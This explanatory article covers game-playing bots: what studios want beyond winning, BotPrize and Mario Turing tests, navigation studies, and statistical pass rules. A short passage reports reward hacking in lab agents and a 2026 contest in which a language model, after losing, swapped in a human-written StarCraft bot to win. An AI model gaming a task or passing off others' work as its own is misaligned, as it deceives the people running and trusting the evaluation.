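# Human-likeness and competence as targets for game-playing bots

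## What studios want from bots besides winning

In video games, a bot is a program that controls a character or side a human could play. Bots command the rival army in a strategy game, fill in for missing players in an online shooter and drive the other cars in a race. *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) distinguishes bots from non-player characters (NPCs), the monsters, shopkeepers and companions that a designer builds to play one role in a story or provoke one feeling in the player.

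The best-known research on game-playing programs aimed to make them strong players. IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world's best chess players, and the teams behind AlphaGo had the same aim for the board game Go. Later projects pursued it in video games, with OpenAI Five playing *Dota 2* and AlphaStar playing *StarCraft II*. Studios usually want something other than strength. A chapter of Game AI Pro, a collection by working developers, contrasts the systems universities study, which maximise their chances of success, with what film animators call the illusion of life.

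Winning is a convenient target because the game already keeps score, but the game does not measure whether a bot seems human or plays cautiously. To train or judge a bot on those qualities, someone has to supply a specification that defines the wanted behaviour. The specification may be a test, a reward, a dataset or a question, and it nearly always relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality that is wanted.

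### The jobs bots do

A bot opponent needs strength first, at least against people who have mastered the game, but it also has to lose to beginners in an interesting way.

A filler bot joins a match that has too few people to start. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, describe a larger-scale use, in which bots populate a new massively multiplayer game until enough people have joined. Resemblance to people matters most here, because the players came to meet people. A bot that replaces a disconnected player enters partway through a match, so it should play about as well as the person who left, and preferably in the same style, since the others had already planned around that person.

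For a teammate bot, style often matters more than strength, because a partner that charges when everyone else holds back is a nuisance even if it shoots well. A teaching bot must be strong enough to show good play, but it must play only in ways the pupil could copy, which rules out any move that depends on a reaction time of a few milliseconds. A playtesting bot stands in for future customers. The studio wants to learn where they will get stuck, which it can't do with a bot that never gets stuck.

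### Four terms and three senses of "human-like"

Competence is how well a bot achieves the game's goal, measured by win rate, score, time or rating. Human-likeness is how closely its behaviour resembles that of people. Believability is a viewer's or player's impression that a person controls the character, or that the character acts as a real one would. Style is how a player does a task when several approaches succeed, such as aggressive or cautious play. For example, two racing drivers can finish with the same time but take corners quite differently.

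"Human-like" needs splitting further, because researchers use it in three senses that come apart.

In one sense, a bot is human-like if it seems to be controlled by a person. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (Tencé, Buche and colleagues, 2010) adopts this meaning and rejects the animators' "illusion of life", because a lifelike character can still seem like software to players.

A bot can also be human-like in the sense that it moves and acts as a person would in reality. A real soldier under fire keeps his head down, but someone playing a soldier hops round corners and runs into gunfire, because dying only means waiting a few seconds. As Tencé and colleagues point out, players know that their actions have no real consequences, so a bot that behaved like a frightened soldier might be realistic but obviously not a player. Realistic behaviour can also be hard for observers to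 understand, because characters sometimes have to exaggerate to make clear what they are doing.

In the remaining sense, which is statistical, a bot is human-like if its play matches human play on measurements such as where it goes, how long it waits and how often it fires. This definition needs no observer. But a bot could match every human average and still do one thing no human could do, which would reveal it as a bot. Tencé and colleagues note that even real people do not usually get perfect believability scores.

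All three senses require a game in which people can reveal something of themselves through how they play. Tic-tac-toe offers only a few legal moves, and in rock-paper-scissors random choice is a good strategy. Świechowski and Ślęzak conclude that such games give a judge too little evidence to tell whether behaviour is believable, and that judging becomes easier as the environment becomes more open-ended.

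### Which human?

Świechowski and Ślęzak listed thirteen challenges in making human-like bots, based on a survey of 54 papers and their own years of writing game AI. The first is human diversity, since a child who has just picked up a controller, an elderly beginner and a professional all count as human players. Older schemes sort players by what they enjoy. One has seven types, including the power gamer, the tactician and the storyteller, and the Bartle taxonomy has four: killer, socialiser, achiever and explorer.

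Skill seems to distinguish players more than temperament does. In research on the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* that Świechowski and Ślęzak cite, skill level was the most important factor separating patterns of play, and weaker players matched against experts showed up as statistical outliers. A test that used expert play as its standard for human-likeness would fail these players, even though they are human. A studio that wants a bot to play like a person therefore needs to specify which people, and at what skill level. This may not yet be possible for a game still in development, since nobody knows how the public will play it.

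### How a bot acquires its behaviour

The technical terms are easier to explain with a toy game, played on a five-by-five grid. The player starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach a door in the top-right corner. A guard patrols the middle column, and a painting with no function hangs on one wall. Each turn, the player moves one square up, down, left or right, or waits.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a bot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In the toy game, the policy takes the positions of the player and the guard and returns a probability for each of the five actions. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s). Engineers can also write the rule by hand, as they mostly do in commercial games.

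A reward is a number that the training process assigns after each action. Suppose the designer sets +1 for reaching a door, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every turn. The shortest route takes eight turns and earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. A player who takes the same route but stops for six turns to look at a painting earns 0.86. Under this reward, looking at the painting counts as a mistake because it lowers the total by 0.06.

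Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise the expected total of its numerical rewards, often with later rewards counted for less. The policy begins by acting more or less at random. Over thousands of games, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to high totals and lowers the probability of the rest. The resulting bot never stops at the painting, and it passes the guard with one square to spare whenever one square is enough, because the designer gave no reward for a wider gap.

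Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human play, without using the reward. A studio might record a hundred people and adjust the network to give high probability to the moves they made, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a. If thirty of the hundred stopped at the painting, the bot learns to stop there about three times in ten. But the hundred included both slow and fast players, and a policy fitted to all of them may not resemble any of them. Świechowski and Ślęzak expect a bot trained on the general population to behave like an average of it. They also note that before release, the only recordings come from developers and testers, who are too few for large-scale training.

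### Where the two targets part

A bot reads positions directly from the game's memory and can act on them at once, so pixel-perfect aim and instant reactions are easy to achieve. Both reveal that the player is a bot, as does collecting an item without looking at it, which bots in *Unreal Tournament 2004* often did.

Developers can take these powers away, for instance by limiting reaction time, but Świechowski and Ślęzak warn that the resulting bot is often too weak to be believable because it cannot do what a competent person does. In real-time strategy games, bots often plan less well than people and make up for it by watching the whole map and controlling dozens of units at once. If they are restricted to human attention, they lose that advantage and still plan poorly. To build a bot that plays as well as a person under human limits, the developer has to replace the lost precision with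 better judgement. That judgement is much harder to program, and it has to run on a home console or computer that is also drawing the graphics.

Even a bot with human physical limits can play unlike a person if it is built to win. Świechowski and Ślęzak watched a bot in the tactical game *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift* that had two units left against one. One of its units blocked the other's line of fire. The bot fired anyway, killed both its own unit and the enemy, and won the match. This was sound play under the rules, but people rarely do it. People also do many things that serve no goal, such as drawing shapes with a magical trail of ice as they run in a *Diablo* game, and an algorithm built to improve play would treat that behavior as noise. A bot that estimates hidden information very well may also look as if it is cheating.

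Adding errors doesn't necessarily make a bot seem human, because they have to be the kind of errors a person would make. At the 2K BotPrize, a contest in which bots tried to pass for people in *Unreal Tournament 2004*, judges quickly ruled out bots that kept repeating a mistake. Getting stuck against the scenery also clearly gave bots away. Much of the evidence on such signs comes from that game, and the signs may differ in other games.

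### What developers say they need

The speaker notes to *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 talk on *Halo* by Butcher and Griesemer, begin by saying that the speakers can offer advice only on making enemies look intelligent, not on making them intelligent. Bungie, the studio that made *Halo*, had collected data on how the strength of enemies affects how intelligent they look. It invited groups of 25 to 35 people who had never played the game, let them play for an hour and gave them a questionnaire. Butcher and Griesemer compared the answers for a version with weak enemies and one with tough enemies.

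| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

With groups of this size, a few percentage points are one or two people, so the slight fall in "too hard" means little. The jump from 8% to 43% in "very intelligent" is harder to attribute to chance. Butcher and Griesemer concluded that smarter enemies seem tougher and tougher ones seem smarter. These enemies were aliens and the question was about intelligence, so the result does not apply directly to bots that should pass for players. It does suggest that, below some level, more competence improves the impression a bot makes.

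Bungie also tried handicapping its early enemies by making them pause briefly between seeing the player and reacting, so that people could surprise them or slip away. Although a human opponent would also need a moment to react, players thought the pause was a bug and said it made the enemies look dumb, so the designers removed it from every character.

Some strategy game designers have questioned whether the AI should try to win. Soren Johnson (2008), who had worked for years on the *Civilization* series, asked "Do we even want the AI to win?" in the description of a talk entitled "Playing to Lose". Johnson distinguished "good" AI, which acts as the player's opponent, from "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design, and argued that *Civilization* could never have a fair difficulty level at which the computer plays the same game as the human. *Playing to Lose*, a later page on Johnson's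 site Designer Notes, places the series somewhere between the two extremes. Shafer (2012), another designer, observes that a very smart AI is not necessarily a good one, since some players would rather roleplay than face a merciless opponent.

In *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, Johnson (2010) also warns against weak bots, taking up a complaint by the journalist Tom Chick about *Empire: Total War*. Chick's fondness for the game rose as he learned the rules, then collapsed when he found that the computer could not play by them. Its armies could not mount an effective invasion by sea, so a player who knew this could stop guarding the coast. Johnson thinks weak play does the most damage in symmetrical games, where computer and human play under the same rules. In an asymmetrical game such as *Super Mario Bros.*, the enemies are obstacles that the designer can tune to any difficulty. *Rise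 of Nations* avoided the invasion problem by changing the rules so that land units turn into boats when they reach the shore. On this account, competent bots keep a strategy game interesting after the player has learned it, and a designer can sometimes achieve that competence by simplifying the game.

Jacob and colleagues gathered the widest set of statements by interviewing seventeen people who make bots and NPCs: seven at large studios, four at independent ones and six at industrial research labs. The sample is small, it grew by personal referral, and the lab staff were building demonstrations rather than products for sale. Even so, several complaints recur across employers. Seven participants stressed the designer's control over what a character does. Two engineers from large studios said that an effective bot is harder to design for a novice than for an experienced player. An engineer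 at an independent studio said the difficulty is finding actions that are worse than the best but still interesting to play against. How developers weaken a bot also matters. An easy enemy in a story campaign can fire slow projectiles that the player dodges, but this would break the illusion in a match against bots, where developers instead add random error to the aim.

Some participants said they judged the result by win rates or the ratio of kills to deaths. Several wanted human-like behaviour, including an engineer at a lab who asked only for actions that make sense, whether or not they are optimal. For a designer at a large studio, the most important question was "Is it fun?" Copying people does not guarantee fun. One participant warned from experience that imitation without guardrails can produce toxic bots, which improved reviews for a while but hurt player feedback in the long run.

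Some of the lab staff had also had problems with numerical targets. One designer described reward hacking, in which an agent finds an exploit that earns reward without completing the task, and which was noticed because the scores were suspiciously high. An agent can also meet a win condition without doing the intended task. In October 2026, language models competed in a *StarCraft: Brood War* contest in which they had an hour to write a bot. After repeated losses, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra substituted Stardust, a strong bot written by a person, and the organiser then rolled its code back (Kotzer, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, 2026).

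Another lab engineer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed had found that better training curves did not necessarily mean a better game for the player. This engineer preferred to ask whether the bot was fun to play against and looked like it was doing the right thing. Answering those questions required recording the bot's games at regular intervals and having someone watch them.

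## Turing tests played inside the game

In a bot Turing test, people judge whether behaviour in a game comes from a human or a bot. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The best-known version for games is the 2K BotPrize, which the computer scientist Philip Hingston started in 2008 with sponsorship from the studio 2K Australia.

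In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) asked whether players could tell from the game alone if an unknown opponent was a person or a bot. A bot passes if they cannot tell. Turing offered his test as a way to study machine thinking, but Hingston did not claim that a bot that passed could think. The bot only had to appear human, and programmers could use any method that achieved this.

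The contest used *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooter in which players collect weapons around an arena and earn a point for each kill. People saw the arena on a screen, while bots received messages about visible opponents, noises, damage and items, along with a network of waypoints showing where they could walk.

### Ratings after the match, 2008 and 2009

In 2008, five judges each played five ten-minute matches, each against one person and one bot. The human opponents were students who played reasonably well but not at expert level. Hingston told them to play as they normally would and offered a cash prize, so they were trying to win rather than to seem human. All characters looked the same and had random names such as "player265". Hingston also disabled chat, which would have given the bots away, and cut weapon damage to a fifth of normal so that judges had time to observe.

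After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "human". To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston justified this 80% mark by comparing BotPrize with the Loebner Prize, a contest for chat programs in which judges had to pick which of two contestants was human. If a person replaced the program, each of the two people could expect to be picked only half the time. BotPrize judges could call both opponents human, so a real person could in principle score 100%.

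No bot passed, though two bots fooled two judges each and another fooled one. Three of the five people passed, and the other two convinced only two judges each, the same number as the winning bot. Still, every person had a higher average rating than every bot.

Competence did not predict these ratings. A bot called ISC made more kills than any other player, human or bot, but ranked eighth of ten for human-likeness. Judges were usually right when they took good tactics, aggression or adaptation to an opponent as signs of a human. They made more mistakes when they relied on skill or predictability. One judge marked down a human player who "ran in perfect circles", and several programmers misled judges by making their bots miss.

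For the 2009 contest, Hingston added weapons with altered effects that the programmers did not know in advance. One froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds. To benefit, a player had to notice that the target could not move and then switch to an ordinary weapon. People adapted easily. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) reports that each bot fooled one judge and that every person again outscored every bot.

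### The judging gun

In 2010 Hingston moved the judging into the game. Every player, human or bot, carried a gun with two firing modes, one for bots and one for humans. Choosing the right mode killed the target at once and earned the shooter ten points, while choosing the wrong one killed the shooter and lost them ten. The two modes looked and sounded identical to onlookers, and the gun worked only once on each opponent, so nobody could find out whether an opponent was human by trying both.

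A player who is right with probability p gains an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points per shot. A pure guess (p = 0.5) gains nothing on average, and the shot beats an ordinary one-point kill only if p is above 0.55, so people had to look for evidence before shooting if they wanted to play well.

The server recorded each shot as a vote. A player's humanness rating is the share of the votes it received from human players that were for "human". Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *Botprize 2010* that their bot, UT^2, received 33 votes from human players, 9 of them for "human", which gives a rating of 27.3%.

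The gaming site TechRaptor reports that from 2011 the shot did no harm. It labelled the opponent "BOT" or "HUMAN" as a reminder, and the shooter could change the label as often as they liked.

| Year | Method | Best competing bot | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Rating after the match | Human to 2 of 5 judges | 3 of 5 passed |
| 2009 | Rating after the match | Human to 1 judge | All rated above every bot |
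| 2010 | Gun that kills | 31.8% | 35.5% to 80.0% |
| 2011 | Gun that labels | 37.5% | – |
| 2012 | Gun that labels | 52.2% | 41.4% on average |

The organisers also put the game's own built-in bot into the 2010 matches. It scored 35.4%, more than any bot that researchers had entered and almost as much as the lowest-rated person. Neither this bot nor the winning entry used the judging gun. Schrum and colleagues concluded that making no judgements is better for a bot than making bad ones.

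### What a rating of 52% means

Two bots passed in 2012. MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2%, and UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9%. The next bot scored 36.0%. New Atlas gives the pass mark as 50% and reports that only two of the four human players reached it, the better of them with 53.3%. TechRaptor gives the pass mark as the median rating of the human judges. Both bots passed under either rule, because two of the four people scored below 50% and none scored above 53.3%, which puts the median at 51.7% or lower.

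The human average of 41.4% means that judges mistook the typical person for a bot in almost 59% of their votes. They mistook the typical bot for a person in 34.2%. Had they voted equally often on people and bots, they would have been right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The winning scores also rested on very few votes. In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report 27 judgements for UT^2 and 23 for MirrorBot, which works out at 14 and 12 "human" votes respectively. If one of each bot's "human" votes had gone the other way, UT^2 would have scored 48.1% and MirrorBot 47.8%. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News, in *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, that the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had won a warm-up contest a month earlier. Still, with so few votes, either bot's true rating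 could plausibly lie between a third and 70%.

The university announced that its bot was more human-like than half the humans it played against. Gizmodo described the bots as apparently "more human than human", but objected that real people should have scored 100% and that the judges had plainly failed to recognise them. The objection is mostly right, because people are human whatever they score. A bot that outscores them has only shown more of the signs that these judges associated with people.

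The 50% pass mark made the 2012 BotPrize result look more decisive than it was. When judges must choose between a person and a machine, a machine they cannot tell from the person would score 50%. BotPrize judges voted on each player separately, so a bot they could not tell from people would have scored the same as people did, about 41% in 2012. Both winning bots scored higher, but with only 27 and 23 votes cast on them, the margins were too small to show that they seemed more human than the average human player.

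### How the two winners worked

MirrorBot spent most of a match running ordinary routines for moving, aiming and shooting, which Polceanu had tuned by hand to remove signs that it was a bot. It headed for random spots near each waypoint, since bots that run exactly from point to point are easy to recognise. When no enemy was in view, it looked towards the second waypoint ahead, which made it seem to anticipate corners.

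MirrorBot used a different routine when it met a player who was not attacking it. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues explain in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* that the bot recorded the other player's aim, movement, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon, frame by frame, and then played them back. It reversed the directions so that it faced the other player and kept a constant distance. It also waited before each copied action so that the total delay matched human reaction time. Polceanu's settings allowed the bot to copy a player for about eight seconds at a time.

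MirrorBot copied players it did not consider a threat, which was a good way to pick out judges. *Optimising Humanness* (Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva) points out that a player who does not attack is probably a judge. The judging gun also did no damage, so MirrorBot did not count someone firing it as a threat. Polceanu told TechRaptor that the bot was "borrowing" the humanness of the person it copied, and *MirrorBot* (Polceanu, 2013) argues that mirroring helped to raise the bot's rating.

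At every step, UT^2 checked eleven modules in a fixed order of priority and gave control to the first one whose conditions were met. Getting unstuck came first, followed by picking up useful items, judging, fighting and chasing, with exploring near the bottom. UT^2 fired the judging gun to look like someone taking part in the judging game, not to judge accurately.

To help UT^2 move around, the Texas team stored recordings of human players' positions and movements on each map, leaving out passages where opponents were present. To get unstuck or explore, the bot looked up a recording that passed near its position and followed that path. If the recording ended or the replay failed, it tried another, and it used a standard route-finding algorithm when none was available. In the team's own tests, a version with recordings got stuck less often, and for less time, than one without.

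The team evolved a neural network for combat by repeatedly keeping the networks that performed best and making altered copies of them. They selected for damage dealt, damage avoided and few collisions with walls. Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot rewarded only for eliminating enemies evolves towards perfect aim, so the team reduced UT^2's accuracy at long distances and during fast movement. UT^2 also chased particular enemies to its own disadvantage, imitating the way people hold grudges.

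Both bots met the target as Hingston defined it. He stated that the contest had no concept of cheating and that a bot's internal mechanism did not matter. The two methods are not equally useful to a studio. MirrorBot's best trick depends on opponents who stop fighting to inspect it. Judges do this far more often than ordinary customers, so a filler bot in a commercial match would seldom get to use the trick. UT^2's recordings help with bots getting stuck against the scenery, a fault any player might notice, but only on maps where people have already played.

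Later evidence on MirrorBot is mixed. Mora and colleagues showed 61 volunteers 20-second clips of fights and asked which players were human. The volunteers judged MirrorBot human 38.5% of the time and NizorBot, a rival it had beaten in the BotPrize, 46.7% of the time, but the clips were short and the gap amounts to ten votes. People who watched recordings for the 2014 BotPrize put MirrorBot slightly ahead.

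### Judging while playing

Voting during the match made the contest much easier to run, but it also changed the behaviour Hingston wanted to measure. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues argue that playing while judging divides a judge's attention and influences the behaviour being judged. In 2010, some participants concentrated on identifying bots and others on the shooting. Some complained that the event was neither a proper game nor a proper experiment.

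The scoring rules gave people a reason to act like bots. Anyone who mistook a person for a bot and fired died instantly, so imitating a bot convincingly was a good defence. Togelius and colleagues report that some judges did try to appear less believable, and that one of them was rated below every bot. But in the scores that Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen list, every human entrant finished above every competing bot. The incentive was still real. Human players had no stake in the judges' verdicts in 2008 but did from 2010. Making the gun harmless in 2011 removed the penalty for shooting a person by mistake.

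A judge's skill also affects the verdict. In 2008 one of Hingston's judges, an AI researcher who rarely played video games, beat a bot and decided it could not be human because any human should have won. The judge was right, but the same reasoning would have classed a human beginner as a bot.

A judge who plays in the game can set up situations and see what the opponent does, whereas someone watching a recording has to hope that the players happened to do something revealing. John Wiese, another judge in 2008, found a way to evade pursuers that relied on a quirk of the map. Human players understood what he was doing and found a counter, but bots never worked it out. The Texas team noticed that judges in 2010 would shoot to miss, or run off and wait, to see whether the opponent would respond.

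Probes can also mislead. In 2008, one judge turned invisible and took an opponent's continued pursuit as proof that the opponent was a bot, but it was a person. Hingston thinks the contest software probably kept showing the judge's name above the invisible character.

In the 2014 BotPrize, half of each player's final score came from judges in the match and half from people who watched video online, which allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of rating. Polceanu and colleagues averaged each half separately for the four human players and the six bots.

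| Judged by | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the match | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| Viewers of video | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Scores were about five times higher when judges watched the game than when they played in it, but the gap between people and bots was around four percentage points with both methods. Viewers were more willing to call a player human, but on these figures they were not much better at telling people from bots. Ten players in total are too few to settle which method is more accurate. The results do show that a fixed pass mark means little, because a rating of 50% would have been extraordinarily high from judges who were playing and low from viewers.

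MirrorBot won again with a combined score of 46.7%. The best of the four people scored 49.7%, so no player, human or bot, reached the 50% needed to count as human. One of the maps had low gravity, and people gliding through the air moved so predictably that they looked like bots. Polceanu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing bots' scores with those that people get under the same conditions. Polceanu had an interest in this recommendation as MirrorBot's author, but the human scores alone support the argument.

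### Super Mario with spectators

*Super Mario Bros.* has only one player-controlled character, so nobody can judge from inside the match. The Turing Test track of the Mario AI Championship, a series of contests on a copy of the game, therefore used spectators as judges. For *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship* (2013), Shaker, Togelius and colleagues recorded three bots and two human players, an expert and a novice, on three short levels. They showed 73 people pairs of videos and asked which player was more human-like, with "both equally" and "neither" as further options.

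| Player | Times shown | Times chosen as more human-like | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| VLS (bot) | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| TomAgent (bot) | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| WSU-Mario-CAT (bot) | 65 | 6 | 9% |

VLS finished above the expert, but neither that difference (p = 0.72) nor VLS's gap to the novice (p = 0.16) was statistically significant. The method has one clear advantage over the BotPrize rating, which is that spectators compared two players, so a general tendency to suspect bots could not lower everyone's score.

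The bot VLS moves as if coins and platforms attract it and enemies and gaps repel it. To make it play more like a person, its creators showed 30 testers a video of the bot next to one of a person and asked seven questions about which was better at skills such as collecting coins and crossing gaps. Where the answers favoured one side, they adjusted the strength of the attraction or repulsion to bring the bot closer to the person.

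WSU-Mario-CAT came last by a wide margin. Its creators had trained it mainly to finish levels, and it ran to the right, ducked for no reason and picked up few coins. People tended to stand still now and then, apparently to think, which the bots seldom did. An earlier bot in the championship was a more extreme case. It cleared every level in the 2009 contest, and a video of it drew a million views because its play was so unlike a person's.

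Shaker and colleagues suggest, based on the expert's score, that spectators easily mistake an expert for a bot and that a bot can imitate an expert's style more easily than a beginner's. But they had only one expert and one novice, so the difference between the two scores may reflect the individual players rather than their skill levels. The difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

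### Replacing a player who has left

Contest judges know that bots are present and look for them. Pfau, Smeddinck and Malaka wanted to know whether people would notice a bot during ordinary play, when it replaced a player who had lost their connection. They built an online fighting game, *Korona:Nemesis*, and released it on Steam. *User perceptions of player substitution with Deep Player Behavior Models* describes a four-week field study with 312 participants in which the researchers simulated such replacements during matches.

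Some substitutes were conventional bots that followed hand-written rules. Others were deep player behaviour models, which use imitation learning to copy the individual player they replace. The researchers asked the remaining players whether they had noticed a substitution, how believable the substitute was and whether it performed like the person who had left.

Players detected the rule-based bots but could not distinguish the learned models from the original people. Some suspected a learned model, but they reported no greater change in performance or predictability than players who believed everyone had been human. Players in the same game noticed the rule-based bots, which suggests that they did not miss the learned models simply because they weren't paying attention.

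The most likely explanation is that a model of the departed player continues the way of moving and fighting that the others in the match have already seen, including the mistakes. A rule-based bot has the same habits whoever it replaces, so the character's behaviour changes abruptly when the bot takes over. It also has a smaller repertoire, and repetition soon becomes noticeable in a fighting game.

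The learned models also faced an easier task than a BotPrize entrant. A real person had already created the impression of a human player, and the models only had to maintain it until the match ended, while their opponents were busy trying to win.

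## Tests in which judges watch recordings

Judges who watch recordings cannot probe the players as BotPrize judges could, but they also don't have to fight while judging. Recordings also let researchers control what judges see. Researchers can pair two clips of the same task, edit out anything that gives the answer away, and show the same pair to a hundred people.

The Mario contest used recordings of whole levels. Researchers at Microsoft and the game studio Ninja Theory tested only navigation, a skill characters need in almost every 3D game.

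### Two bots that judges could recognise

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, reduced a modern combat game to one task. A character drops onto a map of about 500 by 320 metres and has to reach a target that appears at one of 16 places. People took 26 seconds on average.

Devlin and colleagues trained two bots by reinforcement learning. Both received +1 for reaching the target, −1 for dying, −0.01 for every step and a further reward for getting closer to the target. Both had eight actions: do nothing, move forward, or turn left or right by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. The "symbolic" bot received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" bot also received a coarse image showing how far away things were, which the researchers expected to make it move more like a person. Both bots learned to reach the target reliably, so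 judges could not identify them by a failure to find it.

The judges were 60 volunteers recruited through internal mailing lists. Half saw six pairs of clips comparing a person with the hybrid bot, and the other half saw six pairs comparing a person with the symbolic bot. Everyone also saw four pairs comparing the two bots. For each pair, judges answered "Which video is more likely to be human?", explained their choice and rated how certain they were. The researchers had cut the last one to three seconds from the human clips because the players had to stop the recording by hand and stood still while they did it.

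On average, judges picked out the person in 84% of pairs with the hybrid bot and 77% of pairs with the symbolic one, where guessing would give 50%. Both bots did the task well, but judges could usually still tell them from people by how they moved.

The comparisons between the two bots are harder to interpret because the bots' order differs between the two measures. Judges in both groups tended to choose the hybrid bot as more human, as the researchers had predicted. But judges were slightly better at telling the hybrid bot from a person than they were with the symbolic bot (p = 0.046), although a bot that looks more human should be harder to tell from a person.

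The preference for the hybrid bot also depended on what else the judges had seen. Judges who had compared it with people chose it over the symbolic bot 78% of the time, while those who had compared the symbolic bot with people chose the hybrid 62% of the time (p = 0.013). Devlin and colleagues had matched the clips across the groups, so they thought the footage was unlikely to explain the difference and suggested that earlier clips might have influenced later judgements. The results fit this idea, since each group saw a different bot in all ten of its pairs and chose that bot more often than the other group did. A studio that asks testers which of two bots looks more human could therefore get a different answer by changing the other clips in the session.

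### The changes that made a bot pass

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, began by watching the two bots to find out what gave them away. They saw three faults. The bots swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, they often ran into walls, and they sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The researchers then retrained the hybrid bot with these changes:

| Problem | Change |
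|---|---|
| Sudden turns | A penalty for changing the camera angle by more than a set amount |
| Running into walls | −0.05 for each collision |
| Moving slowly | −0.01 for each step that covers less than 220 map units |
| Coarse steering | Six turning angles on each side (18 to 90 degrees) in place of three, making 14 actions in place of 8 |

With these numbers, twenty collisions cancel the reward for reaching the target. The extra actions matter because the old bots could not turn by less than 30 degrees and had to zigzag to approximate a gentle curve. The researchers changed the reward and the actions together, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

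After training, all three bots needed about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, to reach the target. The new one, which Milani and colleagues call the reward-shaping agent, therefore gained its human-likeness with little or no loss of competence on this task.

The researchers recruited new judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each judge watched six pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip showed a person playing and the other a bot. The researchers told judges to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map. This at least partly settles which kind of human the bot should resemble.

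| Bot | Judges | Median accuracy | Middle half of judges | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

The typical judge identified the person in five out of six pairs with the old bots and in three out of six with the new one, the result expected from guessing.

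Judges' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are correct. They did not seem to notice when they were guessing about the reward-shaping bot. On a scale from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain), their median rating was 2.17 both for that bot and for the symbolic bot, which they usually recognised. Clips of the symbolic bot averaged about 8 seconds, against 15 for the hybrid, and Milani and colleagues think this may have made judges less sure of answers that were mostly right.

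### What it takes to pass

Devlin and colleagues compared their judges with chance but set no rule for passing. Milani and colleagues introduced the rule that a bot passes if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 0.5. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping. For the reward-shaping bot, they drew 92 judges at random from the 92 who took part, allowing repeats, and recorded the median accuracy of that sample. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the range that held the middle 95% of the medians as the interval.

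The weakness of this rule is that a small study makes it easier to pass. Suppose judges pick out the person in 60% of trials. For n independent trials with observed accuracy p, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose judges recognise a bot in 60% of trials, and the bot passes if the 95% confidence interval for that rate includes 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. With 50 trials the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74, so the bot passes. With 500 trials it runs from 0.56 to 0.64, so the bot fails, even though judges recognise it equally often, because more trials make the estimate more precise.

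Milani and colleagues had more judges for the reward-shaping bot than for the others, so they repeated the calculation 100 times with random groups of 50 judges. The interval always included 0.5, and on average it ran from 0.44 to 0.63. This makes the three studies comparable, but it adds little evidence that the bot passes, because passing is easier with fewer judges.

Using a median makes the rule even more lenient. A judge who sees six pairs can only score a whole number from 0 to 6, and the median moves in the same large steps. If every judge had the same chance of being right on each pair, the median would tend to stay at three out of six until that chance reached about 58%. The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 in the table is therefore compatible with judges who do somewhat better than guessing, even though it looks extremely precise.

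For example, suppose the 92 judges had been right in 55% of their 552 judgements. Their median accuracy would most likely still have been 0.50, so the bot would have passed. It would have failed a test based on their average accuracy, because the interval around that average, treating the judgements as independent, would have run from 0.51 to 0.59, which excludes 0.50.

The judgements were not really independent either, because everyone in a study saw the same six pairs. If one of the human clips showed someone playing oddly, all 92 judges saw it. Recruiting more judges gives a better estimate of what people think of those six pairs, but does not show how the bot would do in other pairs.

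An equivalence test would require evidence that people and the bot are nearly indistinguishable, whereas the rule above requires only a lack of evidence that they differ. The researchers would first choose a margin too small to matter, such as five percentage points either side of chance. The bot would then pass only if the whole interval lay between 0.45 and 0.55. No bot could pass with 50 trials, since even a score of exactly 0.50 has an interval of 0.36 to 0.64. A bot with that score would need about 385 independent trials to pass. A larger study would therefore improve a good bot's chance of passing, whereas under the existing rule it can only reduce that chance.

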